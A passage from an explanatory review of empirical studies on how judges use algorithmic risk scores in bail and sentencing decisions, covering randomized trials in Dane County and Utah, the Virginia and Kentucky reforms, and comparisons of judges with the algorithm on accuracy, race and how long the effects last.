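The PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by similar amounts in both places, 5.6 percentage points in Dane County and 6.0 in Utah, and it recommended release about equally often. But the effect on defendants differed because of how the judges had been deciding without the score. Dane County commissioners were more lenient than the recommendations, especially toward people with high scores, so greater agreement meant more cash bail for those people. Utah judges were far harsher than the recommendations, so greater agreement meant more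 release. To predict whether a score will put more people in jail, a court therefore needs to know how its own judges' decisions compare with the recommendations attached to that score.

The Utah judges hardly responded to recommendations against release. They released about 15% of those defendants with or without the PSA, so they had little room to become stricter.

### Why the Utah verdict depends on the price of cash bail

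Imai and colleagues give the rate of new arrests for each combination of decision and recommendation. Combining them gives an overall rate of about 16.2% when the judge did not have the PSA and 17.1% when the judge did. The increase is about 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Taking these estimates at face value, showing the PSA for 1,000 defendants would spare 53 of them cash bail and lead to about 8 more people with a new arrest. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how the harm of cash bail compares with the harm of a new arrest. If a new arrest counts as 1 and each cash bail decision as *c*, the PSA does more good than harm when

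53c > 8

or when *c* is above about 0.15. A person who thinks that requiring cash bail is a quarter as bad as a new arrest should favor showing the PSA, while one who thinks it a tenth as bad should not. At the upper end of the margin of error, with 23 more people arrested, the threshold would be about 0.43. If the true effect on arrests is zero or below, the PSA is better at any positive cost.

Imai and colleagues carry out a more elaborate version of this calculation, and they likewise find that the case for showing the PSA grows stronger as the cost of cash bail rises. They also let people attach costs to what would have happened under the other decision. For this purpose they divide defendants into four types:

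- "Safe" defendants would have no new arrest under either decision.
- "Preventable" ones would be arrested again only if released without cash bail.
- "Backlash" ones would be arrested again only if given cash bail, perhaps because jail cost them a job.
- "Hopeless" ones would be arrested again either way.

An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens after release, so it gives a high number to both preventable and hopeless defendants, even though cash bail changes the outcome only for the preventable ones. The earlier Dane County analysis has the same limitation, because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been arrested after release, even if the bail made no difference. If Danser and colleagues are right that only 5% of people are deterrable, many of those "correct" decisions prevented nothing.

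Imai and colleagues propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type, but they have not built one. No one can observe a person's type because the judge makes only one decision, so the researchers restrict how the losses from the two outcomes can combine, which lets them estimate the average loss from the data. Adding a small amount of "regret" about giving cash bail to people who would have been fine without it tends to widen the range of losses at which the PSA is preferable. Larger amounts weaken this effect because the formula then also adds regret about releasing people whom cash bail would have stopped.

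This way of evaluating new decision rules assumes that the researchers have accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later conduct. They used a language model to turn the officers' statements into variables they could adjust for. The assumption is more believable in Utah than it would be in Dane County, where lawyers spoke at hearings. It may still fail if a judge's own search turned up something important that the adjustment does not capture. The simple comparison of cash bail decisions with and without the PSA doesn't need this assumption, because judges were randomly assigned to see the PSA or not.

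### How a trial's design can affect its result

Both trials gave judges the score for some defendants and withheld it for others. A judge who has seen hundreds of printouts may start to assess defendants by the PSA's criteria even without one, for example by giving more weight to earlier missed court dates. The online workers in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment seem to have learned from scores in this way. If judges do too, the cases without a score no longer reflect ordinary practice, and the trial will underestimate the score's effect.

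Statisticians call this kind of influence between cases spillover. The researchers kept only first arrests to avoid one form of it, in which a decision in a person's earlier case affects a later one. Imai and colleagues also tested whether the presence of the PSA in earlier Dane County cases affected later decisions, and found no statistically significant effect.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this test could not have detected the most important form of spillover. The test reshuffles which cases had the PSA while keeping the overall share the same, so it can detect whether the order of cases matters. But if a judge responds to how often the score appears overall, the judge's behavior will stabilize after enough cases, and reshuffling them will make no difference.

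They suggest that people like to be consistent. A judge who gets a printout in only half of cases may prefer to handle every case the old way, and might follow the score more if it were always there. In their model, the judge's responsiveness, which is the chance of following a recommendation the judge disagrees with, grows with exposure:

responsiveness = b + a × (share of cases in which the judge has seen the score)

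Suppose that *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, and that the recommendations are for cash bail 10 percentage points more often than the judge would impose it. In a trial that shows the score in half of cases, responsiveness is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and showing the score increases the use of cash bail by 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. If the court then adopts the score for every case, responsiveness rises to 0.6 and the effect to 6 points, so the trial's estimate would be a third too low.

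The bias can also go the other way. Judges may be able to act on only a limited number of warnings, because jail space or patience runs out. Seeing more high-risk scores would then make them less responsive, and a trial that shows the score in half of cases would overestimate the effect of showing it in all cases. Raji and Liu's third possibility is that judges lose trust in the score as they see it make mistakes. That seems less relevant to bail, because judges rarely learn the outcome of one case before deciding the next.

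Raji and Liu applied these models to the Dane County data, using two or three simulated judges with different shares of scored cases. Changing the shares altered the estimated effect of the PSA by as much as a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the researchers programmed the judges to respond to exposure, the results show how much the design could matter if real judges behave this way, but not whether they do.

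Raji and Liu propose randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do, or so that different judges see it at different rates. This requires many judges, since otherwise one unusually strict judge could determine the result. They report that a single judge made all the decisions in the early Dane County data, so that trial could not have used this design. Relying on one judge also limits how far its early results apply to other judges.

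Even if greater exposure made commissioners more responsive to the score, defendants' conduct might not change. If the shift at a score of 5 were three times as large, 39 percentage points instead of 13, and 5% of the people affected were deterrable, new arrests in that group would fall by about two percentage points, which is less than the trial's margin of error for all cases combined.

From January 2020, judicial officers in Dane County had the PSA for every assessed case, according to MDRC (2023), a research organization that studied the county's pretrial services. Comparing the officers' decisions just before and after that date could have provided an accidental test of the exposure theory, by showing whether they followed the recommendations more once they always had the printout. But the pandemic shut the county down in March, leaving about two months of ordinary cases to compare.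 The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results in January 2024. According to its *2024 Year in Review*, commissioners may use the scores but do not have to follow the recommendations.

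## What happened in courts that adopted scores

Most courts that use risk scores adopted them for everyone at once, without a randomized trial. Researchers can use these courts' records to check whether the effects found in experiments also appear in ordinary practice and whether they last.

### Virginia: sentences moved but the totals did not

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, legislators set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and the state's Sentencing Commission built a risk score to choose them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied what happened after the score went statewide in July 2002.

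The score applies to people convicted of drug offenses, theft or fraud who face jail or prison under the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines. It adds up points for the offense, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. If the total is below a cutoff, a box on the judge's cover sheet recommends "Alternative Punishment". Judges have to turn to later pages to find the score.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who had nearly the same scores but different recommendations. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Judges therefore paid attention to the recommendations, but they followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion.

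That comparison can't show what the score did to sentencing overall. For that, Stevenson and Doleac used people convicted of felonies that the score did not cover as a control group, and looked at the two years before and after adoption:

effect of the score = change among eligible defendants − change among ineligible defendants

This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. The Sentencing Commission's detailed records show only trivial changes in sentencing rules over the period. Prosecutors and probation officers did get easier access to juvenile records when the score was introduced, but that change applied to both groups.

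The average chance of incarceration and the average sentence stayed about the same. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. Legislators had wanted fewer nonviolent offenders incarcerated, but judges apparently treated an unchecked box as a reason to be harsher as much as they treated a checked one as a reason to be lenient.

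In the 2019 version of the study, the share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, although moving prison time from safer to riskier people should have reduced reoffending. In an appendix to the later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate a rise of 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about one point either way. That range includes no change but almost rules out a meaningful reduction. Some of the 2019 estimates suggested fewer new charges over five to seven years, but sentences in that sample also seemed to rise slightly, which could explain the decrease without better targeting. In the final version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable reduction in incarceration.

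One reason may be that the score had an AUC of only 0.579. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with extra information, but its AUC was 0.591, so a better formula would not have helped much. They point out that the score covers only fairly similar, low-level offenders, who are harder to rank than a more varied group. The other likely reason is that judges did not want to act on age, the score's most important input.

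### Whom Virginia judges treated differently at the same score

The table shows how sentences differed between groups when the risk score, the guidelines' recommended sentence and the judge were the same. The figures are estimates from the 2023 appendix, converted into percentages. Those estimates also adjust for the researchers' own risk score.

| Characteristic | Difference in sentence length |
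|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, more than the 9 points added by five or more earlier adult incarcerations. Judges still treated youth as a reason for leniency. After adoption, the likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 percentage points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations.

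Among people with the same total, a young defendant who gets many points for age must get fewer for other things, so some of the apparent leniency toward youth could be leniency toward a short criminal record. Adjusting for the recommended sentence, which depends partly on the record, should remove much of this problem, but perhaps not all. The same applies to unemployment, which also adds points. Even so, the result for unemployed people does not show the extra harshness toward the poor defendant that Skeem and colleagues found when judges saw risk information.

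The racial difference is harder to attribute to the score. Judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the state adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the statewide gap changed afterwards, although they could not rule out a relative increase of 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the cutoff, however, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to those of white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because these judges were more often lenient toward white defendants with high scores. This finding is concerning, but the researchers identified these judges with a noisy measure and hesitate to generalize from it.

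Full compliance would have come closer to the legislature's goal. According to the 2023 appendix, incarceration among eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if every low-risk defendant had served no time, or by 7 points if those facing prison had served a year in jail instead. But full compliance would also have led to longer sentences for young people and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, slightly more reoffending.

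### Kentucky: separating the recommendation from the score

In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring bail judges to consider a risk assessment, and recommended that they not set money bail for anyone with low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018) studied this change. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and rose more for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

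A before-and-after comparison of Kentucky's 2011 reform measures the effect of the whole policy. Judges there could already see risk levels before the reform, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used it to estimate the effect of adding a recommendation. High-risk defendants served as the control group because the policy gave judges no new recommendation for them. Relative to this group, decisions without money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

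Part of that increase came from the policy making judges consider risk levels that some of them had previously ignored, rather than from the recommendation. To estimate how often judges had used the levels before the reform, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Judges appeared to have used them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

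A simpler check produced a similar result. Some people charged with misdemeanors had no risk factors, so judges would have learned nothing new from a "low risk" label. The share of decisions without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group.

Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation and the released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same thing about a separate Virginia score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. Even so, after the state introduced it, the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by about 5 percentage points, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made leniency easier to defend. But Kentucky judges may have been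 deferring to state policy, which would produce the same pattern even if they had no fear of blame.

### Race and the same score in Kentucky

In an earlier version of the Kentucky work, Albright (2023) found that the recommendations widened the gap in money bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, making white defendants more likely than Black defendants to avoid it.

This could happen even if no judge treated the two groups differently. Suppose judges in two counties release 40% of moderate-risk defendants in each group without money bail, and after the reform the rate rises to 60% for both groups in one county and stays the same in the other. If three quarters of the state's white defendants and one quarter of its Black defendants are in the county that changed, the statewide rate becomes 55% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants. The reform has then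 created a 10-point gap between people with the same score.

Stevenson and Doleac conclude from Stevenson's work and a 2019 paper by Albright that regional differences of this kind explain most of the increase in racial disparity. But judges also seem to have read the same label differently. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study in which judges rejected the release recommendation more often for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. In effect, "moderate" meant low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. (The article credits the study to Stevenson, but it appears to be Albright's.)

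That would be a disparate interaction in a working court, though court records are weaker evidence of one than an experiment.

### How long the effects lasted

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. They compared defendants from just before and just after the change. Nonfinancial bonds, which let people leave jail without paying, rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

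Those figures are relative changes. If half of all defendants had been detained before, a reduction of 8.5% would be about four percentage points. The comparison is most convincing for the first few weeks, when little else is likely to have changed. Other changes in the court or its caseload can build up over time, so the timing of the effect's disappearance is less certain than the initial change.

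The effects also shrank in Kentucky and Virginia, but more slowly. By early 2016, Kentucky had lost more than half of its initial increase in release without bail. The state switched to the PSA in 2013, so the later figures are for a different tool. In Virginia, the difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. Judges there diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants in the early years, but 35% to 40% by 2017.

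The judges had the score in most or all eligible cases, and they followed it less as time passed. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty made judges pay attention at first, or that judges tried the score and did not find it useful. Whatever the reason, this decline counts against one possibility Raji and Liu raised about the Dane County trial, that judges become more responsive once they have the score in every case.

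### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Overrides can be useful if judges have relevant information that the formula doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests this with 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's own tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended detention for the 16% with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

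Every judge saw the scores throughout the study, so the results show how well judges used their discretion, but not whether having the scores made them better or worse. The study compares each judge with a hypothetical rule that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest scores. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the rule releases the 80% with the lowest scores. Matching the release rates prevents a strict judge from looking skillful just for detaining more people.

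A rule that releases every defendant below a score cutoff would release some people whom judges detained, and no one can observe whether those people would have missed court or been arrested again. This is called the selective labels problem. The city assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below different score cutoffs to estimate how the rule would have performed.

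Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than releasing people at random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm's rule, an increase of about 15%. The published version of their paper reaches the same conclusions.

The claim about random release is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies a rate of about 9% among the people they detained. But a standard error of one point in the overall estimate becomes about six points for this smaller group, so the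 detained defendants may have been riskier than the released ones.

The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. They were not simply more obedient, since they overrode it about as often as the others. The researchers could not reliably identify individual judges, so they compared a group likely to have done worse with a group that had a better chance of having beaten the algorithm. Both groups used the facts in the score in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information:

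- The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well.
- The stronger judges were more likely to detain people accused of violence against an adult, or those for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to others. These facts did predict misconduct.
- In a survey, the weaker judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

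The weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After they held a hearing about someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, these judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely changed. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict which judges did better, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

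These differences are suggestive but explain only a small part of the gap. The misconduct rate among defendants released by the weaker judges was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. Those judges' predictable use of all the information the researchers had coded from the case reports accounted for one point of that.

Part of the stronger judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. At the same risk score, they were 9 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges set money bail more often. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release.

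This result and the seemingly conflicting one from Dane County can both be true. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations would have produced more false positives than the commissioner did, but they also called for more cash bail. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of difference by holding the release rate equal.

### Why judges follow some scores and not others

The records show when judges depart from a score but not why. Sino Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), judges told Esthappan that they used scores to get through lower-stakes cases quickly, even when they doubted that the scores were legitimate. They were wary of low scores for people accused of sexual assault or violence against a partner. Some thought the formula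 weighed the facts wrongly, and some worried about their reputations if they released the person. Others used a score to explain an unpopular decision.

These accounts fit the idea that scores protect judges from criticism, but they also suggest a limit. Judges in Virginia said a low score helped them justify leniency toward sex offenders, while some of the judges Esthappan interviewed did not trust a low score in such cases. Perhaps a low score protects a judge who already wants to be lenient but does little to persuade one who doesn't. Neither set of interviews can establish how common each attitude is.

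How judges act around elections also suggests that they consider public reaction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little.

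Some judges don't believe in the scores. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia judges always or almost always considered the nonviolent risk assessment, and 38% relied primarily on their own experience. One judge compared using it to going to psychics. Garrett and Monahan also found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the assessment. Other judges may ignore a recommendation for diversion because they have nowhere to send the defendant. Other work by Garrett suggests that judges divert low-risk people more often in counties that have an alternative such as mental health treatment.

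Other officials also affect how much a score counts. About 30% of apparently eligible Virginia defendants had no risk assessment. This was partly because the researchers defined eligibility too broadly, but officials also sometimes skipped the assessment, especially when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always toward detention. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) observed such officers at work and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organizational pressures. A judge's apparent response to a score in court records may therefore have started with another official's decision.

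### Combining the studies

In 2019, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the pooled results, courts and agencies using risk assessments had lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). The reduction in incarceration is sizable, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small. If half of a group would otherwise be incarcerated, an odds ratio of 0.63 lowers the share to about 39%. If 30% would otherwise reoffend, a ratio of 0.85 lowers that to about 27%.

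The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution than the size of the effects. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to have a serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. Places often adopt a score as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, and researchers without a good control group will attribute the results of the whole effort to the score. In Virginia, where the study had a control group, the incarceration rate did not fall.

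The 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues, which found little evidence of racially disparate impact, has a similar weakness. Its finding is compatible with the results from Virginia, where the racial gap did not change on average statewide but widened among the judges who responded most to the scores.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This is reasonable for average outcomes over several years, but it understates how much individual decisions can change. In Virginia, averages stayed stable while some people received longer sentences and others shorter ones, and in Kentucky, the recommendations had a large effect at first. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also take the scores' declining influence in Virginia as reassurance that judges do not come to rely on them too heavily. The decline is evidence against blind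 reliance, but judges who stop using a score may be ignoring good advice as well as bad.

### Comparison with the lay experiments

Judges and online workers both follow risk scores only partly, and both are usually less accurate when they depart from them. The main difference is that a minority of judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have been more accurate than the algorithm. Unlike most online workers, these judges had information that the algorithm lacked.

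After Virginia adopted its score, sentence length increased about a quarter more steeply with predicted risk, but the average sentence did not clearly change. This also resembles Green and Chen's 2020 bail experiment, in which showing the score made detention increase more steeply with risk but changed the overall detention rate only slightly. Court records cannot show whether judges gave risk more weight or only estimated it differently.

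Findings on race are inconsistent in both the experiments and the court studies. The Kentucky findings, like Green and Chen's, suggest that people take a score more seriously when it counts against a Black defendant. Virginia's statewide racial gap did not change, which is closer to Fogliato and colleagues' finding of no racial difference in how workers used the score.

The lay experiments are a poor guide to whether scores reduce crime and how long their effects last. In most of them, showing a score made predictions more accurate, but reoffending in Virginia did not fall. Each participant took part for less than an hour, so the experiments could not have shown that the effects would fade over months or years.

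The experimental and court results conflict most clearly on age. Workers in Green and Chen's 2018 experiment tended to predict higher risk than the score did for younger defendants, while Virginia judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than the score and guidelines would suggest. The workers only had to make a prediction, whereas the judges also had to decide how much punishment a young person deserved.
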